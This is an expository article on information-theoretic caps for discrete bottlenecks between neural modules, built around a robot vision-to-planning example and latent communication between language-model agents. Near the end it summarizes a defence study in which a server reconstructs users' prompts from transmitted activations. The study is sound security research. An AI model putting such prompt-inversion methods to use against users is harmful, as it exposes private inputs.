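# Discrete and quantized bottlenecks as hard limits on information between neural modules

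## Modules, messages and the measurement of information

Many neural systems consist of modules that pass results to one another. A robot may have one network that processes camera images and another that chooses movements, and a language-model agent may pass the text of a web search to another model. A discrete bottleneck is a point in such a system where the first module can send only one item from a finite list, such as a word, a table entry or a short string of bits. The basic question is what a limit of N possible messages guarantees about the information the second module can get from the first.

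A module here is any part of a neural system, or a whole model within a larger system, that one can treat as a single sender or receiver. An interface is where one module's output becomes another's input, and a message is what crosses the interface in one use. The receiver learns about the sender to the extent that the receiver's internal state depends statistically on what the sender held, though "learns" does not imply understanding.

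The running example is an invented robot. Its vision module processes a camera image and sends the planning module eight codes. Each code is the number of an entry in a codebook, a fixed list of 512 vectors that both modules hold. Picking one of 512 entries takes 9 binary digits (bits), because 2^9 = 512, so the whole message takes 8 × 9 = 72 bits. The number of possible messages is N = 512^8 = 2^72, or about 4.7 × 10^21, and all the images the camera could take must share them.

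X is the information the vision module holds, M is the message, and N is the number of possible messages. S is all other input to the planning module, such as an operator's instruction and the battery level. Y is the planning module's resulting state.

### What usually crosses an interface

Most neural modules send vectors rather than codes. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, often thousands of them, each in the floating-point format that computers use for fractions. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares the size of a language model's hidden state, which is its internal working vector, with that of a text token, the word or word fragment that the model writes out. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each comes to 40,960 bits, while a token is roughly 15 bits. The robot's 72-bit message is equivalent to just under five tokens, and the hidden state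 is about 570 times larger than that message.

The 40,960-bit figure measures storage and probably overstates how much information the vector carries. In its appendix, *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) instead assumes that a vector of d numbers mixes d independent features, each of them absent, positive or negative, which gives 3^d distinguishable vectors. For d = 2,560, that is about 4,060 bits, or some 270 tokens, so the gap to a single token shrinks tenfold but is still very wide. A floating-point vector also comes from a finite set, since a computer can store only finitely many of them, but the resulting limit, though valid, is nearly useless because it excludes so little.

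Robots with vector interfaces already exist. *LeVERB* (2025), a controller for humanoid robots, uses one latent vector (a vector whose meaning is learned in training, not set by a designer) as the one-way interface from a vision-and-language module to an action module. *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut* (Lin, Shailesh and colleagues, 2026) sends all visual information to the action module through 100 latent vectors. This is the same arrangement as in the invented robot, but without the codebook.

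Adding the codebook changes one step. The vision module still computes a vector, but the system then compares it with every entry in the codebook and passes the nearest entry to the planning module instead. This is vector quantization, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built into a neural network that compresses and reconstructs images, speech and video. The chosen entry may contain hundreds of numbers, but that doesn't affect the 72 bits, because the planning module already has the codebook and the only new information is which entry was chosen.

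Quantization discards whatever distinguished the original vector from others assigned to the same codebook entry. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes the same loss when a language model turns a hidden state into a word. The state may have represented several plausible next steps, or doubt about which one was right, but only the chosen word remains.

In one experiment, van den Oord and colleagues compressed each frame of a simulated 3D environment into three codes, each from a codebook of 512 entries. A whole frame therefore took 27 bits, fewer than a single 32-bit floating-point number. The reconstructions were imperfect, but they often preserved the room layout and nearby walls. The decoder filled in the fine texture from what it had learned about such rooms in training, so some of the detail in the reconstructions did not come from the message.

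### Why anyone would want the narrower interface

The most obvious reason to use a discrete bottleneck is compression. Van den Oord and colleagues replaced 128 × 128 colour images with 32 × 32 grids of codes, which cut the number of bits by a factor of about 42.6. The reconstructions were only slightly blurrier than the originals.

A second purpose is generalization, meaning good performance in situations unlike the training data. In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021) start from human language, in which two people with different experiences of cats can still use the same word, "cat". They report that sharing a codebook between modules improved generalization in several kinds of network.

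People also hope to inspect or limit what passes between modules. Someone could go through 512 codes and look at what each one tends to accompany, whereas Zhu and colleagues point out that continuous states no longer correspond to explanations a human can read. A small message also leaves less room for unwanted information.

Neither generalization nor efficiency strictly requires discrete codes, though. When Lin and colleagues added their continuous interface to four robot models, success on a benchmark with altered cameras, lighting and backgrounds rose by 3.87 to 10.70 percentage points. (Their method also pretrains the action module without images and trains the interface to predict where the robot's hand should end up, so the gain cannot be attributed to the narrow interface alone.) Some current work on agents is moving away from discrete messages. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (Liu,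 Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text of web-search results with a few latent vectors, which cut the agent's token consumption by 70 to 89 percent and improved its answers. The paper justifies this partly on grounds of capacity, since n text tokens can carry at most n × log2(vocabulary size) bits, and vectors can carry more in the same number of input positions. An engineer who makes this switch gives up a low limit on how much information can pass, along with any benefits of that limit.

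### Measuring what gets through

The measurements come from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1957), a reprint of the 1948 paper that founded information theory. The paper treats a message as one selected from a set of possible messages and sets its meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. The theory therefore applies to neural codes, since code 317 can be counted without knowing what it stands for.

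Start with entropy, the average uncertainty of a variable in bits:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log2(1/p(x))

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and p(x) is the probability of each.

- For a fair coin, H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit.
- For a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.

Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, and it then equals log2 of the number of outcomes. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of a race between eight horses. If all eight had the same chance, naming the winner would take 3 bits. If the favourite instead has a chance of 1/2, the next three horses have 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the four outsiders have 1/64 each, the entropy drops to 2 bits. This is also the average number of binary digits that the best code needs per race.

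*A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) separates two meanings of the word "bit". A binary digit is a container, and a bit of information is a quantity of what it holds. A binary digit can therefore hold less than one bit of information, just as a one-litre bottle can hold half a litre of water. The robot's message has 72 binary digits, so it can carry up to 72 bits of information, and the amount it actually carries depends on the images.

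Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and passes on a copy of the result that is wrong 10 percent of the time.

- Before the copy arrives, H(X) = 1 bit. Afterwards the receiver faces 90-to-10 odds, so H(X|Y) = 0.469 bits.
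- The copy therefore carries I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the toss.

Mutual information is symmetric and can never exceed the entropy of either variable. Predictions of a balanced binary label that are 90% accurate, with both kinds of error equally likely, have only about half a bit of mutual information with the label.

The planning module also reads S, so the useful quantity is often what the message adds to what the receiver already has. Conditional mutual information measures that:

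I(X;M|S) = H(X|S) − H(X|M,S)

Toss two fair coins, X and S, and let M report only whether they match.

- A receiver who sees M alone still has even odds on X, so I(X;M) = 0.
- A receiver who has also seen S can work X out exactly, so I(X;M|S) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Side information can thus make a message that seems to carry no information fully informative. It can also make a message redundant. If S already contains the result of toss X, a report of that toss adds no information.

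A Markov chain is a statement about routes. Writing X → M → Y means that the joint probabilities factor as

p(x,m,y) = p(x) p(m|x) p(y|m)

Once M is fixed, Y does not depend on X, or equivalently, I(X;Y|M) = 0. For example, M could be the noisy copy of the coin, and Y could be a second person's copy of M, again with a 10 percent error rate.

- Y now disagrees with the original toss with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.
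- So I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits, down from the 0.531 bits in M.

In every such chain, Y never holds more information about X than M does. This is a standard theorem called the data processing inequality. A real system may not be such a chain. If the robot's planning module has its own connection to the camera, the arrow diagram is wrong and the theorem does not apply.

So far the numbers have depended on how often each input comes up. Channel capacity removes that dependence. A channel is a rule that gives the probability of each output for each input, and its capacity is the largest mutual information it allows over all ways of using it:

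C = max I(X;Y), over all input distributions p(x)

For the channel that copies a coin with 10 percent errors:

- A fair coin at the input gets 0.531 bits through, which is the capacity.
- A coin with 90 percent heads gets only 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits through the same channel.

The best way to use a channel is not always obvious. Pinkard and Waller describe a channel with three inputs. Two are noisy but easy to tell apart at the output, and the third is less noisy but overlaps with the others. Using only the first two conveys 1 bit, and using only the third conveys nothing, because the sender has no choice of input. The best mixture of the three conveys 1.13 bits. For some channels, the exact capacity is very hard to find. The binary deletion channel, which drops digits at random without marking the gaps, is simple to describe, but *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth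 of a Bit* (2026) only approximates its capacity.

Capacity is much easier to calculate for a codebook interface inside a computer, because the codes arrive exactly as the sender chose them. With no noise, the interface conveys the most information when all N messages are equally likely, and that maximum is log2 N bits. This capacity is the interface's bit cap, which is 72 bits for the robot.

### The argument

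The same reasoning applies when the sender and receiver are a single system at successive steps. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) studies agents that keep a running memory as events arrive. It defines a memory as one item from a finite set of size N and makes it the only thing passed from one step to the next, so each step can pass on at most log2(N) bits.

For the robot, the promise would be that the planning module, whatever its size and however long it computes, cannot get more than 72 bits about the camera image out of one message. The argument for that promise is short:

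1. The message takes at most N values.
2. The receiver learns about the sender only through the message.
3. So the receiver learns at most log2 N bits about the sender.

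## Why a finite set of messages caps information

The conclusion of that argument follows from one line of inequalities. If X → M → Y is a Markov chain and M takes at most N values, then

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;M) = H(M) − H(M|X) ≤ H(M) ≤ log2 N

The left side is the information the robot's planning module ends up with about the camera image, and the right side is the 72-bit cap. Each step has a short proof, and each inequality becomes an equality under a simple condition.

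### The proof

The first inequality is the data processing inequality, and it comes from adding up the same total in two orders. Take I(X;M,Y), the information that the message and the receiver's state together give about X. An observer could look at M first and then at Y, or at Y first and then at M:

I(X;M,Y) = I(X;M) + I(X;Y|M)

I(X;M,Y) = I(X;Y) + I(X;M|Y)

This is the chain rule for mutual information. The first line holds because the observer's uncertainty about X drops from H(X) to H(X|M) and then to H(X|M,Y), and the two drops add up to the total. The second line is the same sum with M and Y swapped.

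In a Markov chain I(X;Y|M) = 0, so setting the two lines equal gives

I(X;Y) = I(X;M) − I(X;M|Y)

The last term, I(X;M|Y), is never negative, because although a particular observation can increase uncertainty, observations cannot increase it on average. So I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;M). The two are equal when I(X;M|Y) = 0, meaning that the message adds no information about X once Y is known. A planning module that stores the eight codes meets this condition, but one that keeps only a rough average of them usually doesn't.

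Because mutual information is symmetric, I(X;M) = H(M) − H(M|X), where H(M|X) is the uncertainty that remains about the message M once the vision module's contents X are known. Entropy is a sum of terms that are all zero or positive, so H(M|X) ≥ 0 and therefore I(X;M) ≤ H(M). Equality holds when X determines M, as it does for a vision module that always sends the same codes for the same image. If the module picks codes partly at random, some of the variation in its messages is unrelated to the image.

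That leaves H(M) ≤ log2 N. Phan (2015), in *Model Counting Modulo Theories*, a thesis on how much secret data software reveals, proves it with calculus. At the point of greatest entropy, the equation for each probability is the same, so all the probabilities must equal 1/N. There is also a proof in one line, from the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t:

H(M) − log2 N = Σ p(m) log2(1/(N p(m))) ≤ (1/ln 2) Σ p(m) (1/(N p(m)) − 1) ≤ 0

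In the last sum, each message that ever occurs contributes 1/N − p(m). The 1/N parts add up to at most 1 and the p(m) parts to exactly 1, so the total can't be positive. Equality requires all N messages to be equally likely.

A small example shows all three gaps. Suppose eight images are equally likely and there are four messages, a, b, c and d, so the cap is 2 bits. The sender uses a for four images and b for two. For each of the remaining two, it picks c or d with equal probability. The receiver records only whether the message was a.

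- The messages have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so H(M) = 1.75 bits. This is below 2 because the sender uses some messages more than others.
- The coin toss accounts for H(M|X) = 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 bits, so I(X;M) = 1.5 bits.
- The receiver's record holds I(X;Y) = 1 bit.

With S, the planning module's other input, held fixed, the same steps give I(X;Y|S) ≤ H(M|S) ≤ log2 N, provided that the message is still the only route from X to Y. The cap then applies only to the information the message adds beyond what S already reveals about the image.

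### What the proof does not need

Those steps don't depend on how often each image occurs, so the cap holds for every input distribution, including one that shifts after the robot leaves the factory or one that an adversary picks. The limit is also 72 bits for any encoder, whether the vision module is a lookup table, a very large network or a program written to leak as much information as possible. The receiver's computing power doesn't matter either, because Y can be any function of M and the receiver's own random numbers.

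Counting possible messages gives a bound without estimating anything from samples, which is useful in practice because measuring leakage directly takes a lot of computation. Heusser and Malacaria (2010), in *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, note that computing the exact entropy of a C program's output is roughly as hard as computing all its possible runs, so they count outputs instead. To check that a function has at most N possible outputs, their method calls it N + 1 times on arbitrary secrets and assumes that the first N results all differ. It then uses a model checker, a tool that searches exhaustively for violations of a stated property, to check whether the last result could differ from all of them. If the checker proves that it couldn't, the function leaks at most log2 N bits, whatever the distribution of secrets. They applied the method to four reported vulnerabilities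 in the Linux kernel, and for three of them they also proved that the official patch stops the leak.

### The chance of a correct guess

For guessing, the cap comes down to counting. Suppose X is equally likely to be any of 2^100 values, and the receiver has to name it after seeing one 72-bit message. The receiver can do no better than to fix one guess for each message, since tossing a coin between two guesses never beats the better of the two. That makes at most 2^72 different guesses, so at most 2^72 of the 2^100 values can ever come out right:

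P(correct) ≤ 2^72 / 2^100 = 2^−28 ≈ 3.7 × 10^−9

This is about 4 in a billion. Without the message, the chance would be 2^−100, or roughly 8 × 10^−31, so the message may have helped enormously, but the receiver is still almost certain to be wrong. Extra guesses raise the chance of success at most in proportion to their number, so with a million guesses the receiver succeeds at most 0.4 percent of the time.

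These figures depend on the uniform distribution. If the camera shows the same empty corridor 90 percent of the time, the planning module can guess the image correctly 90 percent of the time without any message. In general, N messages can multiply the best chance of guessing correctly without a message by at most N, which sets no limit when that chance is already high.

Fano's inequality is the average-case counterpart. It works from the conditional entropy H(X|Y), without any count of messages. Let Pe be the probability that the receiver's guess is wrong, and |X| the number of values X can take. One way to remove all remaining doubt about X is to tell the receiver whether the guess was right, which takes at most 1 bit, and then, if it was wrong, which of the other |X| − 1 values is the true one. So H(X|Y) ≤ 1 + Pe log2(|X| − 1), and therefore

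Pe ≥ (H(X|Y) − 1) / log2(|X| − 1)

In the example, X starts with 100 bits of entropy and the message removes at most 72, so H(X|Y) is at least 28 bits. Fano's inequality then guarantees only that Pe is at least 27/100, although counting shows that the receiver almost always errs. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), lecture slides that reproduce part of a 2009 paper by Geoffrey Smith, gives a similar example in which a program reveals 5 bits of a random 32-bit number. Fano's inequality puts the chance of a wrong guess at 81 percent or more, but the actual chance is above 99.999999 percent.

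The gap arises because mutual information is an average. A channel that sends the whole of X with probability 0.72 and otherwise sends "no data" has a mutual information of 0.72 × 100 = 72 bits, the same as the robot's cap. Its receiver names X correctly 72 percent of the time, close to the 73 percent maximum under Fano's inequality. But this channel needs 2^100 + 1 possible messages, so an interface with only 2^72 can't reproduce it. A limit on the number of messages is therefore a much stronger guarantee than a limit of the same size on average information. An engineer who arrives at 72 bits by measuring mutual information, or by penalizing it in training, has only the weaker guarantee.

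### Average leakage and single-guess leakage

The two kinds of measure differ even more in a password check. A program holds a random 64-bit password, someone types a guess, and the program answers yes or no. There are two possible messages, so the cap is 1 bit.

- A yes has probability 2^−64 and contributes 2^−64 × 64 ≈ 3.47 × 10^−18 bits to the entropy of the answer. A no is nearly certain and contributes another 0.08 × 10^−18.
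- The answer therefore leaks about 3.5 × 10^−18 bits of mutual information. (Heusser and Malacaria, who use the same example, give the first term alone.)
- Before the answer, the chance of naming the password is 2^−64. Afterwards, the attacker either has a yes and knows the password, or has a no and can name one of the remaining candidates. Each of these routes succeeds with probability 2^−64, so the total is 2^−63.

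The answer doubles the chance of a correct guess but leaks almost nothing on average. Mutual information is so small because nearly every answer is an uninformative no. Mestel (2019) explains in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* that such an average suits Shannon's original problem, where a sender uses a channel very many times, but not an attack where the attacker sees one output. The average also depends heavily on the prior odds. Heusser and Malacaria point out that if a yes and a no were equally likely, the same program would leak a full bit.

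Smith's paper describes two programs that mutual information ranks in the wrong order. Both handle a random secret, here 64 bits long. Program A outputs the entire secret if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise outputs 1. Program B always outputs the last nine bits, the size of one code in the robot's codebook. A leaks less on average, 8.17 bits compared with 9 for B, but it reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while an attacker who has seen B's output has only one chance in 2^55 of guessing it.

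Smith's remedy was to measure the chance of a correct guess directly. Let V(X) be the probability of the likeliest value of X, which is the success rate of the best guess before any message arrives. Let V(X|M) be the average success rate of the best guess afterwards:

V(X) = max p(x)

V(X|M) = Σ p(m) max p(x|m)

The sum runs over the messages, and each maximum is over the values x. Min-entropy is log2(1/V), and min-entropy leakage is how far the message lowers it:

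log2(1/V(X)) − log2(1/V(X|M)) = log2(V(X|M)/V(X))

One bit of min-entropy leakage means the chance of a correct guess doubles, and two bits mean it quadruples. By this measure, the password check leaks exactly 1 bit.

The same log2 N bounds this measure as well. Since p(m) p(x|m) = p(x) p(m|x), and p(m|x) is at most 1,

V(X|M) = Σ max p(x) p(m|x) ≤ Σ max p(x) = N × V(X)

Taking logarithms shows that min-entropy leakage is at most log2 N. The same bound holds for Y, because the receiver could make any guess from M that it could make from Y.

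If the sender chooses its messages partly at random, the factor can be smaller than N. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009) prove in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* that the largest possible factor is the sum, over all messages, of the highest probability that any x gives to that message. The factor reaches this maximum when X is uniform. The logarithm of this maximum is the min-entropy capacity. If the sender never randomizes and can produce all N messages, every term is 1, so the min-entropy capacity and the ordinary channel capacity are both log2 N.

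With noise, the two capacities can differ. Braun and colleagues compare two channels, each with three inputs and three outputs, that transmit correctly two-thirds of the time. In one, the errors are split evenly between the two wrong outputs. In the other, each input can produce only one wrong output. The table lists these channels with the other examples, assuming every secret is equally likely and giving all leakage in bits.

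| System | Possible outputs | Cap, log2 N | Mutual information | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password check | 2 | 1 | 3.5 × 10^−18 | 1 |
| Program A | 2^61 + 1 | about 61 | 8.17 | about 61 |
| Program B | 512 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Noisy channel, two possible errors | 3 | 1.58 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Noisy channel, one possible error | 3 | 1.58 | 0.67 | 1 |

Neither measure exceeds the cap in any row. Program A also shows why the cap is a better warning than the average, since its average of 8.17 bits understates the danger and its cap is 61 bits.

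### Goals other than an exact guess

A receiver may benefit from a message without identifying X exactly. In *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012) therefore let the analyst define success with a gain function g(w, x), which gives a value between 0 and 1 for guessing w when the truth is x. If g is 1 for the exact value and 0 for everything else, the measure reduces to min-entropy leakage. Other gain functions give credit for a close guess, for guessing part of X or some property of it, or for guessing correctly within a set number of tries. For the robot, g could be 1 whenever the planning module locates the nearest person to within a metre.

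The calculation has the same shape as before. Without the message, the receiver picks the guess with the highest expected gain:

Vg(X) = max over w of Σ p(x) g(w, x)

The receiver picks the best guess given each message m, and Vg(X|M) is the resulting average gain. The leakage under g is log2(Vg(X|M)/Vg(X)). The 2012 paper's main theorem, which Mestel calls the "miracle" theorem, is that this leakage is at most the min-entropy capacity for any gain function and any distribution of X. An interface with N messages can therefore increase the expected gain by a factor of at most N.

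The factor of N arises because a receiver that never gets the message can still pick one of the N messages at random and act as though that one had arrived. It picks the real one with probability 1/N, and its gains are never negative, so on average it earns at least 1/N of what the informed receiver earns. The informed receiver therefore earns at most N times as much as the uninformed one.

When leakage multiplies an attacker's chance of success, the resulting chance depends on the starting one. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues describe a program that holds random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals the password of one user, picked at random. An attacker who wants all 1,000 passwords goes from a chance of 2^−10000 to 2^−9990, which is still hopeless. An attacker who wants any one password goes from 2^−10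 to certainty. Both chances rise by a factor of 2^10, so the leakage is 10 bits in each case, and the harm differs only because the attackers have different goals.

The cap also applies to secrets other than the sender's own input. Suppose the secret is the owner's home address, Z, and a street sign in the camera image, X, gives a clue to it. If the address affects the message, M, only through the image, then Z → X → M is a Markov chain, and the data processing inequality limits the message to 72 bits about the address too. Alvim and colleagues prove the corresponding result for gain functions, showing that leakage cannot exceed the channel's capacity, whatever the correlation between the secret and the channel's input and however well the attacker knows it. An engineer can therefore apply the cap without listing everything that an image might reveal.

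### The objection that the bound is loose

log2 N can be far above the true leakage. Phan writes that the efficient ways of computing a program's leakage return only upper bounds, and possibly very loose ones. For the password check, the cap exceeds the average leakage by seventeen orders of magnitude. A vision module that sent the same eight codes for every image would still have a cap of 72 bits, and it would convey nothing.

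The bound holds even when it is loose. Someone who needs to be sure that the planning module gets no more than 72 bits about the image can rely on the count of possible messages, whether the module actually gets 70 bits or 0. But a loose cap misleads people who treat it as an estimate of what the message carries, or who use caps to rank interfaces. An interface with a 72-bit cap may carry 5 bits in practice, while one with a 10-bit cap carries all 10.

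No proof can lower the log2 N bound without further assumptions. If the sender never randomizes and can produce all N messages, log2 N is the channel capacity, so some distribution of X attains it and any smaller bound would be false for that distribution. A tighter bound requires knowing more about the inputs or the sender, and that knowledge may be hard to get. Phan cites a proof that deciding whether a program leaks less than a given amount of Shannon entropy is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known. It may also be unwise to replace the cap with a much smaller average, since the password check leaks its full bit when leakage is measured by the chance of guessing the secret in one try.

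Undercounting N, the number of distinct messages an interface can pass, is a worse error than accepting a loose bound, because the logarithm of an undercount isn't an upper bound on the information that can get through.

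## Counting the messages an interface allows

The number of possible messages is easy to find for a codebook, but people often get it wrong for other interfaces, usually by counting something else, such as the length of a vector or the precision of the network's weights.

### Codebooks, grids and tokens

A single code from a codebook with L entries can carry at most log2 L bits. Using G such codes side by side, like the robot's eight, allows L^G messages, which can carry at most G × log2 L bits.

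Several codes can also describe a single vector. Product quantization, for example, cuts the vector into shorter pieces and looks up each piece in its own codebook. The number of possible messages is the same as for codes side by side. *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes this scheme and seven others.

Residual quantization works in stages, and each stage after the first encodes the error left by the one before it.

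- The first codebook holds 0, 4, 8 and 12. The nearest entry is 8, which leaves an error of −0.7.
- The second codebook holds −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The nearest entry to −0.7 is −0.5.
- The receiver adds the two entries and gets 7.5.

Each of the two stages picks one of four entries, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 messages and the cap is 4 bits. With more stages, the cap is the sum of log2 of the codebook sizes. If the receiver saw only the sum of the chosen entries, and two pairs had the same sum, the number of distinct messages N would be less than 16, but the cap would still be valid.

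Some image models send two grids of codes, one coarse and one fine. The choices in the two grids multiply, so the cap depends on the total number of codes in both. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) compares one-level and two-level models and finds that reconstruction accuracy depends mainly on how much information the codes hold in total, and much less on how the levels divide it.

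*Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the learned codebook with rounding. The encoder produces a few numbers, called channels, squeezes each one into a fixed range and rounds it to a whole number. For a channel with five levels, the squeezing function is 2 × tanh(z), which always lies between −2 and 2, so rounding gives −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The number of possible messages is the product of the channels' levels, so four channels with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels allow 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 messages, or 9.97 bits.

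Mentzer and colleagues recommend that setting as a replacement for a codebook of 1,024 entries. To replace a codebook of 4,096 entries, they recommend levels of 7, 5, 5, 5 and 5, which allow 4,375 messages. This raises the cap slightly, from 12 bits to about 12.1.

The squeezing is needed to make N finite. As Mentzer and colleagues point out, much work on image compression rounds each number without limiting its range and relies on training to keep the entropy low. Such designs set no finite N, and the low entropy is only an average.

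A binary code is the simplest grid, with two levels per channel. With d channels, it allows 2^d messages and carries at most d bits, so 72 binary channels would match the capacity of the robot's eight codes.

For text, the vocabulary takes the place of the codebook. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most log2(150,000) = 17.2 bits, and 64 tokens carry at most about 1,100. If the sender may stop early, the shorter messages count too. Guo and Guo account for them by capping a memory of up to B tokens at (B + 1) × log2 V bits, where V is the vocabulary size. This cap is looser than necessary, because sequences of exactly 64 tokens outnumber all the shorter ones by about 150,000 to one, so including the shorter ones adds only 0.00001 bits. Sending nothing also counts as a message, so a vision module with that option would have 2^72 + 1 messages.

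A correct count may still be too large to matter. The benchmark that Guo and Guo use requires a theoretical minimum of 110 to 281 bits of memory, which would fit in 7 to 17 tokens. They tested memories of 64 to 512 tokens, all too large for the information-theoretic limit to rule anything out.

| Interface | Possible messages, N | Cap in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One code from a codebook of 512 | 512 | 9 |
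| Eight such codes | 2^72 | 72 |
| Rounded channels with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels | 1,000 | 9.97 |
| 72 binary channels | 2^72 | 72 |
| One token, vocabulary of 150,000 | 150,000 | 17.2 |
| 64 such tokens | 150,000^64 | about 1,100 |
| 4,096 numbers of 32 bits each | 2^131,072 | 131,072 |

### Training through a hard choice

Picking the nearest codebook entry makes a network harder to train. Training relies on gradients, which measure how a small change in each internal number affects the network's error. But a small change in the encoder's vector almost never changes which entry is nearest, so the decoder, the network that reads the message, gets the same input and the error stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero and can't be used to improve the encoder.

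The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator. On the forward pass, when the network computes its output, the decoder gets the chosen entry. On the backward pass, when the training software works out the gradients, it copies the decoder's gradient directly to the encoder's output, as if the lookup had not happened. For rounding, Mentzer and colleagues write this in one line:

x + sg(round(x) − x)

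Here sg stands for "stop gradient", which means treating the bracket as a constant when computing gradients. If x is 2.3, the value is 2.3 + (2 − 2.3) = 2, so the decoder gets the rounded number. But the slope with respect to x is 1, so the gradient passes through unchanged.

This leaves the codebook without a gradient of its own. van den Oord and colleagues therefore add two terms to the training error:

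‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

"Neural Discrete Representation Learning" uses two loss terms to keep the encoder's vector and the nearest codebook entry close together. The first moves the entry towards the vector. The second, the commitment loss, moves the vector towards the entry, because otherwise the encoder's outputs could keep growing while the entries lagged behind. The paper sets the commitment loss's weight, β, to 0.25 and reports that results hardly varied for values from 0.1 to 2.0. A fixed grid needs neither term, since its points never move.

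None of this weakens the limit, because the copied gradient runs from the receiver back to the sender, and the forward message is still one entry from the list.

Soft relaxations are different, because they replace the choice itself. The best known is the Gumbel-softmax, which gives every code a weight:

y_k = exp((log π_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ)

Here π_k is the probability the encoder assigns to code k, g_k is random noise, and τ is a setting called the temperature. As τ approaches zero, one weight approaches 1 and the rest approach 0. Engineers usually start training at a high temperature and lower it gradually.

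At any temperature above zero, the decoder gets a weighted average of codebook entries, and the weights can vary continuously. A hard choice between two codes conveys at most 1 bit, but a soft mixture of them conveys a weight between 0 and 1. The 32-bit floating-point format has about 1.07 billion numbers in that range, so the cap rises to about 30 bits.

When van den Oord and colleagues tried to train from scratch with a relaxation that hardened over time, the decoder always learned to invert it, "so that no actual quantisation took place". A system trained with soft mixtures can still have a valid cap in use if the deployed version makes the hard choice. Anyone relying on the cap therefore has to check the forward pass that runs on the robot.

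Language models can exchange soft mixtures too. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of models that communicate through internal vectors, describes a method called CIPHER. The sender averages the embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens inside the model) of the whole vocabulary, weighted by how likely it considers each token. The average is not limited to a finite list of vectors, even though the vocabulary is finite.

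*StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sends hidden states from one language model to another and moves each vector 30 percent of the way towards the nearest token embedding. This move removes essentially no information, though it looks a little like quantization. The nearest embedding is still the nearest afterwards, so a receiver that knows the vocabulary could identify it and undo the move.

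### Comparing tokens with hidden states

A vector of 4,096 32-bit numbers can carry at most 131,072 bits, about 7,600 times the cap for a token. Papers on communication between language models often use this kind of comparison to argue for sending vectors. Liu compares 15 to 17 bits for a token with a "raw" capacity of more than 40,000 bits for a hidden state of at least 4,096 32-bit numbers. The 40,000-bit figure is true as a lower bound but much too low for those settings. It fits the smaller vector that Zhu and colleagues used, which has 2,560 16-bit numbers.

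For these figures to describe communication, and not only storage, the sender would have to produce nearly all the possible bit patterns, and the receiver would have to react differently to each. Liu and colleagues, whose agents read web-search results as vectors, are more explicit about what they assume. They give m vectors a capacity of

m × d_eff × log2 B

This holds if each vector has d_eff useful coordinates, the receiver can distinguish B values of each, and every combination can occur. A vector needs only 18 such coordinates, with two distinguishable values each, to carry more information than a token from a vocabulary of 150,000. That condition seems easy to meet, so the claim that a vector can carry more than a token is much safer than any particular figure in the tens of thousands.

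Peng and colleagues use the same limit for text, about 1,101 bits for 64 tokens, and add that the capacity of continuous messages depends on numerical precision and on whether the receiver can interpret them. Their experiments bear this out:

- When they doubled the number of vectors from 64 to 128, which doubles the storage, accuracy fell on all five benchmarks. On one coding benchmark it went from 82.3 to 79.3 percent. They blame their alignment method, which has to fit one rotation to all the vectors.
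- When they replaced the vectors with random noise, which takes up exactly as much storage, the average score dropped from 82.4 to 48.8 percent.

The 1,101-bit cap also applies only if the text stops at 64 tokens. In one of the paper's medical examples, the sender's written plan is 185 tokens long, which raises the cap to about 3,180 bits. The vectors come from the last 64 positions, but each can draw on everything the sender wrote earlier, so a position-by-position comparison somewhat favors the vectors.

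### Few dimensions are not few bits

In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) compress the messages between language-model agents to as few as eight vectors and report competitive performance. The robot also sends eight items, but its codes can carry at most 72 bits in total, while eight vectors of 4,096 16-bit numbers can carry up to 524,288 bits.

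Shortening the vectors may not help much either. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) study a phone that runs the first layers of a language model and sends the resulting vectors to a server, which may try to reconstruct the user's prompt. One defence they test keeps only the 256 directions in which the vectors vary most, out of 4,096 in LLaMA-2-7B. An attacker still identified 87.2 percent of the tokens in airline reviews, compared with 88.4 percent without any defence. For legal documents, the figures were 94.6 and 94.7 percent.

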